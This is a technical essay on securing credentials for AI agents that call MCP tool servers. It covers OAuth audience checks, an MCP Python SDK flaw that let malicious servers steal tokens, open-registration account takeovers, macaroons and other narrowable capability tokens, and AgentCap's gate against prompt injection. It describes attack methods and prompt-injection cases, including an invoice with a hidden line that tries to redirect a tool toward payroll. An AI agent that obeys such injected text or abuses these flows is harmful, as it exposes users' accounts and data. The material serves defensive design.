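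Part of the problem is that the rules have changed quickly. A server finished in April 2025 could have followed every rule then in force without checking a token's audience. The first version with a sign-in framework for HTTP came out only eight months before one that discouraged the registration method many servers had adopted.

### How many servers follow them

Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find MCP servers, and confirmed 7,973 live ones by connecting to each. Of these, 3,233 (41%) let anyone use their tools without a credential, 2,312 (29%) relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and 2,428 (30%) used OAuth. The 41% figure overstates the danger, because the open servers that the researchers sampled were mostly tests and demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, with more than 5,000 records that included names and home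 addresses.

The researchers then tested the sign-in procedure on 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. On 81 of them, a client could omit PKCE or switch to a weaker form of it, which removes the protection against stolen codes. The 119 are not a random sample and probably underrepresent better-protected servers, because the researchers could test only servers where any client can register automatically, and they excluded 316 that sat behind strict company access controls.

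The study covered nine kinds of flaw, none of which concerns a token's audience, so it doesn't show how many servers would accept a token meant for another server. It also found that 81 of the 119 servers connect to a further service on the user's behalf. Passthrough is tempting in that situation, so the audience check is clearly needed.

*Exposed by Design* found that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers lacked OAuth, and that fixed tokens in the cases it reported were often predictable or even empty. Arcade's *Rules Are Not Suggestions*, a set of slides from a 2026 developer conference, reports that 67% of servers fail to publish their authorization details properly. About a quarter have errors in the header that should direct clients to those details.

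The hosting company can make a large difference to whether a tool server requires credentials. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), no server hosted by Smithery was open to clients without credentials, compared with 35% of those hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts its own sign-in system in front of every server, so the people who write the servers don't have to build one. The comparison is small, with only seven open servers among those hosted elsewhere.

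An agent's developer can't make someone else's server check a token's audience, but the harness can request a separate token for each server and send it only there. For the 29% of servers that use fixed keys, only the harness's record of which server each key belongs to ties a key to one service. If format.example issued the firm a fixed key, the key would have no audience or expiry for another service to check, so the harness would have to drop it when the origin changes, as it does with the supplier's X-Api-Key.

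## Sign-in steps that send tool credentials to the wrong place

A token's audience limits where the token works once the harness has it. During sign-in, the harness also handles other secrets, such as the short-lived code it trades for the token and sometimes its own long-lived password, called a client secret. Outsiders can influence where these secrets go in two ways. The tool server specifies which authorization server the harness should use, and whoever registered the application chooses where the authorization server sends the user's code.

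### How the harness finds the authorization server

Developers who used OAuth before MCP usually picked the authorization server in advance and registered their application there. An MCP client may meet a tool server for the first time while it is running, so it has to look up the details itself. Zuplo's *OAuth 2.1 authentication for MCP servers*, a guide from a company that sells software for managing web services, sets out the procedure under the July 2026 rules. For the formatting tool, it works as follows:

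1. format.example refuses the assistant's first request and gives the address of a file about itself.
2. The harness fetches that file, which names the authorization server, login.example.
3. The harness fetches a second file, this time from login.example. It contains the issuer (the authorization server's own name, written as a web address), the address of the sign-in page, and the address of the token endpoint, where the harness will trade the code for a token.
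The sign-in then continues as before. The one-time secret in PKCE is a random proof key that the harness makes up. The harness sends only a hash of the key with the sign-in request, and reveals the key itself when it trades the code.

The party asking for a credential therefore also chooses where the harness goes to get one. *From well-known to Well-Pwned*, by the business software security company Obsidian Security, calls this a threat that had never broadly existed in OAuth. The owner sees only the sign-in page. The harness fetches both files and contacts the token endpoint in the background, so a false address goes unnoticed unless the harness checks it. A false address can also point into the firm's own network. Model Context Protocol's security guidance tells clients to check these addresses, and any redirects from them, before following them.

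### The MCP Python SDK flaw

Developers use the official MCP Python SDK to build MCP clients and servers. Until September 2026, a malicious tool server could make applications built with it hand over their credentials for a real sign-in service. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), the SDK didn't always check the information that the tool server supplied about the authorization server. The tool server could name an authorization server that the attacker controlled, or supply sign-in details that listed the user's real service as the issuer but an attacker's address as the token endpoint.

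OAuth's rules already guarded against such details by requiring a client to check that the issuer named in the second file is the one it was looking for. The attacker could get around this check by leaving out the first file. MCP introduced that file only in June 2025. Before that, clients looked for the sign-in details on the tool server's own host, and the SDK kept this procedure for servers that hadn't adopted the new rules. When the first file was missing, the SDK had no independently named issuer to compare with, so it took the details from the host requesting the credential.

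Suppose format.example is malicious and the assistant is already registered with login.example for use with another tool. format.example publishes no file about itself, and its sign-in details give login.example as the issuer. The harness therefore treats login.example as the issuer and opens the sign-in page there. The page is genuine, with the right address and the owner's usual login, so the owner has no reason for suspicion. login.example correctly returns the code to the assistant. The harness then sends the code, the proof key and the client secret to the token endpoint it was given, which belongs to the attacker.

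PKCE didn't help because the harness sent the proof key to the attacker. The key lets the authorization server check that whoever redeems a code also started the sign-in, but it doesn't let the harness check who is receiving the code. The attacker can send the code and key to the real token endpoint and get a valid token. Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, tested this exchange and found that the token had whatever permissions the application had been granted. If the authorization server enforces audiences, the token should work only at format.example, the service named in the sign-in request. The client secret has no such limit and works until somebody changes it.

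The advisory gives two severity scores out of 10, depending on which of the SDK's sign-in components, called providers, an application uses.

| Provider | Does a person sign in? | Score | Does upgrading fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `OAuthClientProvider` | Yes | 6.5 | Yes, after clearing old registrations |
| `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` | No | 7.5 | Only if the developer also sets the issuer |
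| `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider` | No | 7.5 | Only if the developer also sets the issuer |

The higher score is for programs that sign in unattended, because attacking them requires no one's approval. The flaw affected versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1, and versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it. It did not affect tool servers built with the SDK, or clients that connect only to local programs or attach their own tokens.

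In the fixed versions, the client works out which issuer it expects before it fetches any details, and refuses details that name another. But an unattended program uses a secret that a developer obtained from the sign-in service and pasted into the configuration, so the SDK has no record of where the secret came from. Unless the developer also supplies the issuer, the program still goes wherever the tool server directs it. The advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". Version 1.30.0 includes a warning about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default, so a developer could upgrade, see no warning and remain exposed.

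The deprecated provider `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider` has no issuer setting, so its users have to move to another provider. Stored registrations from older versions aren't tied to an issuer either, so developers need to clear them once. Anyone whose application may have connected to an untrusted server should also change the client secret and revoke its tokens.

### Fallbacks that an attacker can trigger

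Falling back to the older discovery procedure was a downgrade, like the move from https to http in a redirect. The attacker only had to leave out the file that the newer procedure starts with. A client can't tell from a missing file whether a server is old or malicious.

MCP handles a missing item more safely for PKCE. An authorization server lists the PKCE methods it supports in its sign-in details, and if the list is absent, the client must stop under Model Context Protocol's security requirements. This locks out some honest servers. The authorization server must be equally strict, because an attacker may be sending the requests. OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025) describes a library that an attacker could cause to skip the PKCE check. Most of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

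Refusing every old tool server may be impractical for a general-purpose agent. A harness that needs the fallback can limit the damage by never using existing credentials with it. If a tool server offers no file about itself, the harness can create a new registration with whatever authorization server it finds there. An attacker who runs that authorization server then gains a registration that can't be used anywhere else.

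### Tying each credential to its issuer

The general remedy is for the harness to store the issuer with every client secret, registration and code, and to send each one only to that issuer's token endpoint. The harness already needs a similar record of which origin each API key belongs to. The issuer record must come from a source other than the tool server, such as the developer's configuration or the registration itself.

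Even when every file is correct, an agent registered with a dozen authorization servers can face what OAuth specialists call a mix-up attack if one of the servers is malicious. The malicious server tries to confuse the harness about which server a returning code came from, so that the harness sends it a code issued by an honest one. According to the proposal behind the new rule, quoted in Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, the attack is more prevalent when a single client deals with many servers.

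Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), authorization servers should now include their issuer in an `iss` parameter when they send back the authorization code. If `iss` is present, the client must compare it with the issuer it recorded and stop the sign-in if they differ. According to the protocol's rationale for the rule, the client must determine the expected issuer before it opens the sign-in page, and the two strings must match exactly.

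This check wouldn't have stopped the attack through false sign-in details, because login.example did send the code and the `iss` value matches the record. On July 31, 2026, version 2.0.0 of the MCP Python SDK was the only client in Zuplo's comparison that checked `iss`, according to the company's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0*, yet it is on the list of affected versions. The harness needs to verify the sign-in details as well as the reply.

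With both checks in place, a malicious tool server can still openly name its own authorization server. The harness would register there as a new client and expose none of its existing credentials, but the owner could give away a password by typing it into a sign-in page that looks like one they know. A harness can reduce this risk by showing the owner the host name and asking for approval before it opens a sign-in page at an issuer it hasn't used before.

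### Letting any application register

The other address an outsider can supply is the redirect URI, or return address, where the authorization server sends the code. It usually belongs to the application that asked for access. An application states its return address when it registers.

MCP made registration automatic because thousands of clients may want to connect to thousands of servers, too many for developers to register by hand. In dynamic client registration, or open registration, an application sends its name, logo and return addresses to the authorization server, which replies with a client ID. Parecki (2026), in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, explains that the server cannot check any of these details. An attacker can register under the name and logo of a well-known assistant, and the consent page will look the same, leaving the return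 address as the only clue to who is asking.

The attacker then sends the user a link that starts a sign-in for the impostor. The user lands on the genuine sign-in page, recognises the name and approves, and the authorization server sends the code to the attacker's return address. PKCE fails here for a different reason than in the SDK flaw. It protects whoever started the sign-in, and here the attacker started it and so holds the proof key (Blanco, 2026, *La vulnerabilidad OAuth en MCP que roba cuentas con un click*).

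The frequently repeated figure that 114 of 119 MCP servers accept any return address comes from the May 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues. Their software sent each server an anonymous registration request with the kind of return address an attacker would use, and counted a flaw if the server accepted it. The researchers then confirmed each case by hand. The software raised 54 false alarms about other flaws but none about this one, so the count is reliable.

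The 119 servers are a narrow group, however. The researchers started with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised open registration and removed 387 duplicates, 573 they couldn't test and 39 that needed no authentication or behaved abnormally. The study shows that almost every server with working open registration places no limit on return addresses, but it provides little evidence about the other 1,310 OAuth servers, which didn't advertise open registration.

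Even after a server accepts the registration, an attacker can take over an account only if a user follows a link and, normally, approves access. But 72 of the 119 servers didn't show the return address on the consent page, removing the one clue a careful user would have. Seven of the nine official vulnerability numbers the study produced were for open registration with unrestricted return addresses. The researchers stopped their tests before accessing anyone's real data.

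### Consent to one application, used by another

Sometimes the user doesn't get a consent page. Many companies sign their users in through a large provider that doesn't offer open registration for applications. Zuplo's *Dynamic Client Registration not supported in MCP clients* lists Microsoft Entra ID and Amazon Cognito as having none, and Okta, Auth0 and Keycloak as restricting it or turning it off by default. An MCP server that relies on such a provider often acts as a proxy. It lets any application register with it, and uses a single client ID of its own with the provider.

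Suppose format.example is an honest proxy of this kind for templates.example, where the firm keeps its layouts. The consent problem arises in this way:

1. The owner connects the bookkeeping assistant. templates.example asks whether format.example may have access, the owner agrees, and templates.example leaves a cookie in the browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers another application with format.example, with a return address on the attacker's host, and gets the owner to click a link that starts a sign-in for it.
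3. format.example sends the browser on to templates.example under the same client ID as before. templates.example finds the cookie and skips its consent page.
4. templates.example sends its code to format.example, which issues a code of its own and sends that to the attacker's return address.
5. The attacker trades the code for a token and uses format.example with the owner's access.

format.example is a confused deputy, with a fault much like that of Tymshare's compiler. The owner's approval was meant for the assistant, but the only name attached to it at templates.example is format.example, which acts for every application that registers. Audience checks don't catch this, because each token goes to the server it names.

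Real servers had this flaw. GitLab's advisory on FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, describes a server that acted as an authorization server for MCP clients and as a client of Entra ID. According to the same advisory, as carried by CIRCL, a Luxembourg computer security incident centre, the victim goes through the whole sign-in without seeing a prompt. Obsidian Security reported similar flaws to vendors in July and August 2025, and according to its *When MCP Meets OAuth*, the vendors fixed them in late September.

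### Three large services in December 2026

More than a year later, Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, found open registration leading to account takeover at much larger services. EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* reports Salt's findings about a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service, which together have hundreds of millions of users. All three asked Salt not to name them.

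In each case an attacker could register an application and use it in a genuine sign-in, but needed a further weakness to get access. Salt described a return-address check that could let codes go to an attacker's server and a consent request that an attacker's site could submit for the user. It also described reused consent, where a service treated a user's earlier approval of an official AI integration as approval of a malicious application. A single click by a user who was already signed in could give the attacker the same access as the user through the service's MCP integration, possibly including business files, advertising tools and some payment functions.

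Salt's announcement doesn't say that anyone exploited the flaws. The companies are unnamed, so outsiders can't confirm the details, but earlier research had documented the same kinds of weakness elsewhere. Yaniv Balmas of Salt Security said that MCP hadn't created a new OAuth vulnerability but had "changed who gets to take part in the OAuth flow". A payments company that used to approve each partner by hand could rely on a loose check of return addresses because it knew its partners, but once strangers can register, anyone can try to exploit that check.

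### Checking the return address

The simplest remedy is for the authorization server to require that the return address in each sign-in request exactly match the registered one. Patterns that accept anything on a familiar domain are unsafe for the same reason that a list of trusted sites is. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 28 of the 119 servers accepted addresses that didn't match, and 15 of those accepted a completely different domain.

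Exact matching stops an attacker from using an honest application's client ID with a different address, but it doesn't stop an attacker who registers their own address, since that will match. In IETF's *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, a discussion among the people who maintain OAuth, Parecki says that a correctly registered address can also be used for phishing. If the authorization server forwards the browser there automatically, for instance after an error, a link that starts on a trusted domain ends on the attacker's page. Blanco describes an April 2026 flaw in n8n, a tool for automating work between applications, that sent users to the attacker's address even when they refused consent.

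A server can instead accept only return addresses on its own list of approved applications. This stops strangers but brings back the manual approval that open registration was meant to avoid. Blanco cites users of the coding tool Cursor who couldn't connect to Atlassian because their return address wasn't on Atlassian's list. In November 2026, a service called Stream Vessel tried a compromise in which anyone can register, but each user approves up to ten return addresses for their own account. The service checks the address after the user signs in, so an attacker's registration is useless unless the user has added the attacker's address.

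### Asking again for each application

MCP's rules require a proxy such as format.example to show the owner its own consent page for each newly registered application before it sends the browser to templates.example. The page must list the application's name, the permissions requested and the return address. The proxy then records the approval for that client ID, so the owner's consent to the assistant can't count for another application.

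Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers*, a guide to the company's sign-in library, describes a function that skips the consent question only if the user has already approved the same application, return address and permissions. The library also ties each consent form to the user's browser with a single-use code and prevents other sites from displaying the page in a frame. One weakness Salt found was that an attacker's site could submit the approval for the user, and these measures prevent that.

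Users may approve even a correct consent page without reading it closely. Whoever registered the application chose the name shown, and checking the address bar doesn't help because the page is on the genuine site. Blanco gives claude-connect.app as an example of a return address that would look legitimate at a glance. A harness can help its own user by showing which application name and return address to expect before it opens a browser. It can't help a user who arrives through a link in an email, because no harness started that sign-in.

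### Identifying an application by its web address

With Client ID Metadata Documents, an application's client ID is an https address where its developer publishes a file listing the application's name and return addresses. When the application asks for access, the authorization server fetches the file and accepts only the return addresses listed there. An attacker can copy a well-known assistant's name and logo into a file, but can't put the file on the assistant's domain. The same client ID works at every authorization server, so the application no longer has to store a separate registration for each.

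The method works well for an application that runs on a website. But a desktop program usually receives its code at an address on the user's computer, where any other local program can listen. Client IDs aren't secret, so a malicious program could present the real assistant's client ID and collect the code there. Parecki lists desktop apps among the problems the method doesn't solve. MCP's requirements describe the same weakness for local return addresses and include a suggestion to show an extra warning on the consent page.

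The check also shows only which domain an application belongs to, not whether the domain's operator is trustworthy. The operator of a lookalike domain such as claude-connect.app could publish a valid file, and the server would correctly report that the application belongs to claude-connect.app. Some servers may accept only domains they know, which again excludes newcomers. And because the authorization server now fetches an address supplied by a stranger, it has to refuse addresses inside its own network, as the harness does when a tool server supplies one.

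MCP has kept the deprecated open registration for compatibility. An authorization server that supports both open registration and the safer method gains little against impostors, because an attacker will use open registration, which has no checks. Until the operator turns open registration off or limits it to known return addresses, the safer method protects only users who notice that the application asking for access has no verified domain.

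## Capabilities: permission that can only be passed on in narrower form

Even a token with the right audience, obtained from the right sign-in service, usually allows more than the next step needs. Suppose the assistant has saved the supplier's invoice in the firm's file store at ledger.example, and the formatting tool has to read it from there. A scope for reading invoices covers every invoice the firm has received. The harness could ask an authorization server for a narrower token, but the server would have to offer a scope that fits one file and be online for each handover. A capability both names a resource and grants permission on it, and with some kinds the harness can make the narrower version itself.

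### Two ways to decide on a request

A service can decide whether to allow a request by identifying the caller. An access list does this by recording which users may open each file, and a browser does something similar when it compares the origins of two pages. Alternatively, the service can check that the request carries permission for this action on this file, whoever sent it.

The difference matters when somebody has tricked the caller. Tymshare's compiler would have passed any identity check, since its licence was real. The confused deputy problem arises when one party supplies the name of a resource and another supplies the permission to use it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which combines the name and the permission.

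Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, applies this to agents. Whoever delegates a task issues a token listing the permitted tools and argument values, and the agent acts under that token. In one example, an agent allowed to read two quarterly reports and search an index passes on permission to read only one of the reports. Injected text could still steer an agent with permission for both reports to the wrong one, so Niyikiza advises making the last token in a chain as narrow as the task permits.

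This works only if the agent has no other way to get access. If the harness adds the firm's general ledger token to every request to ledger.example, giving the agent a narrow token does not restrict it.

### How a macaroon works

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose permissions its holder can narrow without help. A macaroon is a bearer token that contains an identifier, a readable list of restrictions (called caveats) and one signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a keyed hash that turns a key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can recompute the string, but nobody can produce it for a new message without the key, or work out the key from the string.

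The service that owns the resource keeps a secret key K. The procedure is:

1. To issue a macaroon, the service picks an identifier, id, from which it can later find K. A random number will do. It computes s₀ = HMAC(K, id) and gives the holder id and s₀.
2. To add a restriction c₁, the holder computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁), using the old signature as the key. The new macaroon consists of id, c₁ and s₁. It does not contain s₀.
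3. Every later holder can do the same, so in general sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).
4. To check a macaroon with n restrictions, the service starts from K, recomputes the signatures from s₀ to sₙ, and compares the last one with the signature it received. Then it tests each restriction against the actual request and refuses the request if any of them fails.

Anyone holding a macaroon can add a restriction to it offline, because this requires only the macaroon itself. They can't remove a restriction without the signature from before it was added, which the new macaroon doesn't include.

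### One file, read only, ten minutes

Suppose ledger.example has issued the firm a macaroon for its whole account, and the harness holds id and s₀. At 09:05 on December 1, 2026, the harness makes a narrower one for the formatting tool:

```
s1 = HMAC(s0, "file = invoices/supplier-118.pdf")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 2026-12-01 09:15 UTC")
```

It sends format.example the identifier, the three restrictions and s₃. The harness keeps s₀, so the assistant's own access doesn't shrink.

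If a line hidden in the invoice gets the formatting tool to request the payroll file, the signature is valid but the request fails the first restriction. If the tool removes the time limit from the list, the ledger will compute s₂ as the correct signature, which format.example has never had and can't compute from s₃. Changing the file name would require s₀. Adding a later time limit doesn't help, because every restriction must hold, including the original 09:15 limit. If format.example uses a helper program to extract the text, it can narrow the macaroon further by computing s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "time < 2026-12-01 09:07 UTC"), which gives the helper two minutes or less.

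The macaroon also needs no audience field. No other service has K, so no other service could check it.

The service has to understand the restrictions. In the checking procedure that Birgisson and colleagues give, the service must confirm that each restriction is true, so it refuses a request that carries a restriction it doesn't recognize. A missing restriction is more dangerous, because a macaroon that doesn't limit the operation covers every operation, including ones the service adds later. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that introduces deletion, and suggest that it refuse deletion to every macaroon issued before then. ledger.example would need the same precaution if it began to offer payments.

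A macaroon is still a bearer token, so if format.example leaks it, whoever finds it can read one invoice until 09:15. The harness could add a fourth restriction that ties the macaroon to a network address or to a key that only format.example holds.

### Shared secrets and public keys

Checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone who has K can issue macaroons with no restrictions. This is harmless at ledger.example, which both issues and checks the macaroon. But if a company has one sign-in service and fifty tool servers that all hold the key, an attacker who breaks into one server can forge tokens for the rest.

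The alternative to capabilities is for each tool server to send the tokens it receives back to the issuer. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses capabilities in a system where agents pass work to one another. It reports that handing on permission took a thirtieth of the time that token exchange takes, with about half the delegation delay and as little as a third of the network traffic. These savings come from handing on permission without involving the central server, though the service at the end of the chain still has to contact that server before it acts.

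Public-key versions remove that last call. Each holder signs the narrower token with a private key, and anyone who knows the first issuer's public key can check the whole chain. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes Biscuit, one such version, as a sequence of signed blocks that carry facts, rules and checks in a small logic language, which the receiving service evaluates locally.

Speed used to be a strong argument for the shared secret. On a server from the early 2010s, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC and 458 for a signature with RSA, a common public-key method. Generating a new RSA key pair, which each handover might need, took 54,000 microseconds. Even the slowest of these operations adds little delay for an agent that waits seconds for a language model, and newer signature methods are much faster.

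To check a public-key chain, a service needs all the earlier tokens, so the last agent in the chain receives the broad tokens as well as its own narrow one. Neil Madden, reviewing Niki Niyikiza's draft on the OAuth mailing list, asked what stops that agent from using one of the earlier tokens. Macaroons avoid this problem because the earlier signature is gone. Niyikiza (2026) replied that every token in the draft belongs to a particular key and that using one takes a fresh signature from that key, so copying the broad token isn't enough. But this protection disappears if several agents share a private key, as they easily might when one harness runs them all.

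| | Macaroon | Public-key chain with bound keys |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | The issuer, or anyone the issuer trusts with K | Anyone with the first issuer's public key |
| Why a holder can't drop a restriction | The earlier signature is missing | The earlier token needs someone else's private key |
| What a thief needs | The macaroon | The chain and the private key |
| What each agent must keep safe | The macaroon | A private key of its own |

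### Expiry and early cancellation

Suppose the owner cancels the task at 09:07, but the formatting tool's macaroon is valid until 09:15. Because ledger.example checks every macaroon itself, it can reject this one as soon as it receives notice of the cancellation. Deleting the record behind the identifier would work, but it would also disable the assistant's own macaroon, which has the same identifier. Keeping a list of withdrawn macaroons would be better.

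A service that checks a public-key chain offline can't detect a cancellation unless someone notifies it. Niyikiza's draft leaves cancelling individual tokens out of scope, calls the trade-off inherent in offline checking, and recommends short token lifetimes. In *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, Asor (2026) lets each token point to a published status list, and the service keeps a copy of that list. A service whose copy predates the cancellation will still accept the token until it fetches a newer list.

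Macaroons offer a third way, in which the holder demands fresh proof from somebody other than the issuer. Birgisson and colleagues regard these third-party caveats as their main innovation. Suppose the firm runs a small service, tasks.example, that knows which tasks are active. The harness can require its confirmation without involving ledger.example:

1. The harness makes up a new key k. It encrypts k under the current signature, which gives v = Enc(s₃, k). It also makes a message m, encrypted for tasks.example, that contains k and the condition "this task is active".
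2. It adds both to the macaroon as a restriction: s₄ = HMAC(s₃, v :: m), where :: joins the two as a pair.
3. format.example sends m to tasks.example, which decrypts it and checks the task. If the task is active, it returns a second macaroon that starts from d₀ = HMAC(k, m) and expires after one minute.
4. format.example ties the second macaroon to the first, for example by hashing the two signatures together, and sends both to the ledger.
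5. The ledger recomputes the chain as far as s₃, uses s₃ to decrypt v, and so obtains k. With k it can check the second macaroon.

Once the owner cancels, tasks.example stops confirming, and format.example loses access within a minute. The ledger has no record of tasks.example and doesn't contact it. The fourth step prevents a service that receives the second macaroon by mistake from using it to satisfy a restriction on one of its own macaroons. The formal definition hashes a pair for every restriction, and ordinary restrictions, such as the file name, have a zero in place of v. This scheme requires an extra request each minute and a service that stays online, so it loses some of the benefit of narrowing tokens offline.

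### Drafts for tokens that agents can narrow

No internet standard yet defines a token that an OAuth client can narrow by itself. Several people have proposed one in drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. Anyone can post a draft, and the IETF regards drafts as works in progress that lapse after six months unless a new version replaces them.

Niyikiza's and Asor's drafts are similar, and Asor intends them to converge. In both, each holder signs a narrower token that includes a hash of its parent token. Without that hash, an agent with two parent tokens for different tasks could present a child of one as a child of the other. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly lets an application sign a token for another application without contacting the authorization server. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*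 (Hassan, 2026) puts the chain in an HTTP header and requires the receiving service to check every link.

Sweeney's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) instead describes an online system that keeps the real OAuth tokens away from the agents and can cancel a whole tree of delegations at once. The IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) is more about accountability and extends an access token with a verifiable record of who delegated to whom.

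| Draft | Who does the narrowing | Latest version | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niyikiza | The holder, offline | June 15, 2026 | December 17, 2026 |
| Li and colleagues | The holder, offline | July 24, 2026 | January 25, 2027 |
| Sweeney | An online system | July 2026 | January 29, 2027 |
| Hassan | The holder | September 2026 | March 6, 2027 |
| Asor | The holder, offline | September 2026 | March 7, 2027 |

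All five are individual submissions that no working group had adopted. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told the OAuth group on June 1 that 32 drafts on agents had arrived in six months, seven of them about delegation, and that the group had no agreed way to choose among them. July notes from the IETF's group on identity for software services recorded plans for a call to adopt a general document on agent authorization. That document combines existing standards and deliberately defines no new protocol.

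In the drafts, each signed token restates its whole permission, so the receiving service has to check that a child's permission lies within its parent's. In Asor's draft, a parent's `crm.*` covers `crm.read` but not `crmx.read`, and a child that leaves out one of its parent's limits is invalid, since a missing limit would mean no limit. A mistake in this check can let an agent widen its own permission. Macaroons avoid this risk because they only accumulate restrictions, so the service never has to compare two permissions. Niyikiza calls the comparison rule the novel part of the draft and says that its formal verification is still in progress.

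In return, the restated permissions are more precise than scopes. Niyikiza's format can limit a tool's argument to an exact value, a range or a list. If a token limits any of a tool's arguments, the service must refuse every argument the token doesn't mention. The signature for each call covers the tool's name and arguments, whereas a DPoP proof leaves out the request body. However, the draft doesn't specify how to send a chain with a request, and MCP has no obvious place for one. Taken literally, MCP's rule against tool servers passing on other services' tokens would also stop format.example from presenting the harness's macaroon to the ledger, although the harness made it for that purpose.

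Researchers outside the IETF disagree about how widely macaroons can be used. *AIP* (2026) describes them as well suited to simple cases inside one organisation, where everyone who checks a token is trusted, and reports that researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed agent tokens built on them. Veski and colleagues prefer macaroons to Biscuit for agents that exchange many small messages, because Biscuit tokens are larger and slower to process.

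Veski and colleagues also address how broad the first token's permissions should be, which token formats leave open. Their system compares the user's request with descriptions of all the available permissions and puts only the closest matches into the first macaroon. On sets of more than 3,100 operations, it found every permission needed for about 90% of requests, in under 20 milliseconds. For the rest, the agent starts without a permission it needs, and no agent further down the chain can add it.

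### AgentCap and the check before every tool call

An agent's developer doesn't have to wait for services to accept new tokens. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, put the capability check inside the agent system, between the model and its MCP tools. It works as follows:

1. The model proposes a tool call and declares a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill.
2. A gate outside the model compares the call with a policy that the developer has written. It refuses if the tool isn't in the catalogue, the purpose isn't allowed for that tool, the agent hasn't completed a required earlier step, or the agent already holds a permission that must not be combined with this one. It also refuses if a sensitive argument came only from an untrusted source, or if the agent has misbehaved too often.
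3. If every check passes, the gate signs a token for this agent and session that covers one action on one resource, a set number of calls and a short period.
4. A separate gateway checks the token's signature, expiry and remaining calls, and whether the gate has since revoked it. It also confirms that the right agent is presenting it for the right action and resource. Only then does it forward the call to the tool.

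In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call, and the agent must check the balance first. The policy also marks the recipient as a sensitive argument, which is the check on argument values that Mellafe Zuvic found missing from the defaults of three popular toolkits.

To trace an argument, AgentCap records which values the model has received and from where. The developer labels the user's request and selected fields of the firm's own systems as trusted, and free text from documents or web pages as untrusted. A payment to an account number that appears only in a supplier's PDF fails the check, but it passes if the number is also in the owner's request. The model's judgment of the PDF doesn't affect the result. The rule blocks some legitimate payments, because a new supplier's account number usually appears only on the invoice. The owner would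 then have to enter or confirm the number somewhere that the policy trusts.

Suresh and Gao tested the system on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed under attack.

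| Test and model | Attacks succeeding, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0.00% | 75.68%, 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0.00% | 72.96%, 65.37% |

Without any attack, the agents completed 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points fewer tasks with AgentCap than without it. Under attack, AgentCap completed 74.88% of AgentDojo tasks. Progent, an earlier system in which the model generates the policy itself, completed 59.64% because it often blocked legitimate arguments that the generated policy didn't cover.

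The zeros should be read with caution. Both models ran under the same policies, so the older model's remaining failures show that the policies had gaps, and GPT-5.4 must have owed part of its perfect score to its own resistance. Suresh and Gao traced the gaps to unmarked sensitive arguments, unlabelled untrusted fields, and attacks aimed only at changing the agent's written answer, which never passes through the gate. They wrote the AgentDojo policies by hand while consulting the task descriptions, and froze them before the tests. Developers who can't foresee what their users will ask for will write worse policies. Each figure also comes from a single run.

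AgentCap's penalties for refused calls could be a nuisance in practice. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8. The first refused call multiplies it by 0.7, lowering it to 0.56, and each normal call then closes 1% of the remaining distance to 1. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for a payment. By these formulas, an agent refused once for forgetting to check the balance needs 79 normal calls before it can make a payment. Three refusals in a row lower the starting score to 0.274, and the system then revokes all the agent's permissions.

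AgentCap offers fewer ways to narrow a permission than macaroons do. A child token must have the same action and resource as its parent, and only the number of calls, the lifetime and the number of further handovers can shrink. An agent with permission to read all the firm's invoices therefore can't pass on permission to read only one. The developer has to arrange for the gate to issue that narrower token directly. Tran-Truong and colleagues also allow a child to narrow its purpose, data, operations and destinations.

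The checks take very little time. Issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds, and verifying a chain of three took 151.4, using modern public-key signatures.

### Origins and capabilities in the invoice task

Origins are the simpler fit for fetching the invoice. The supplier gave the firm a fixed key and has no software that could check restrictions on it. The harness needs only a server's address to decide whether to send it the key, so this works for any server on the web without the server's cooperation. Origins also work for public pages, where there is no permission to narrow.

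The supplier may still be using a capability. If its redirect to files.example contains a one-time permission, the link both identifies the file and allows the download. Birgisson and colleagues classify such unlisted links as pure bearer tokens.

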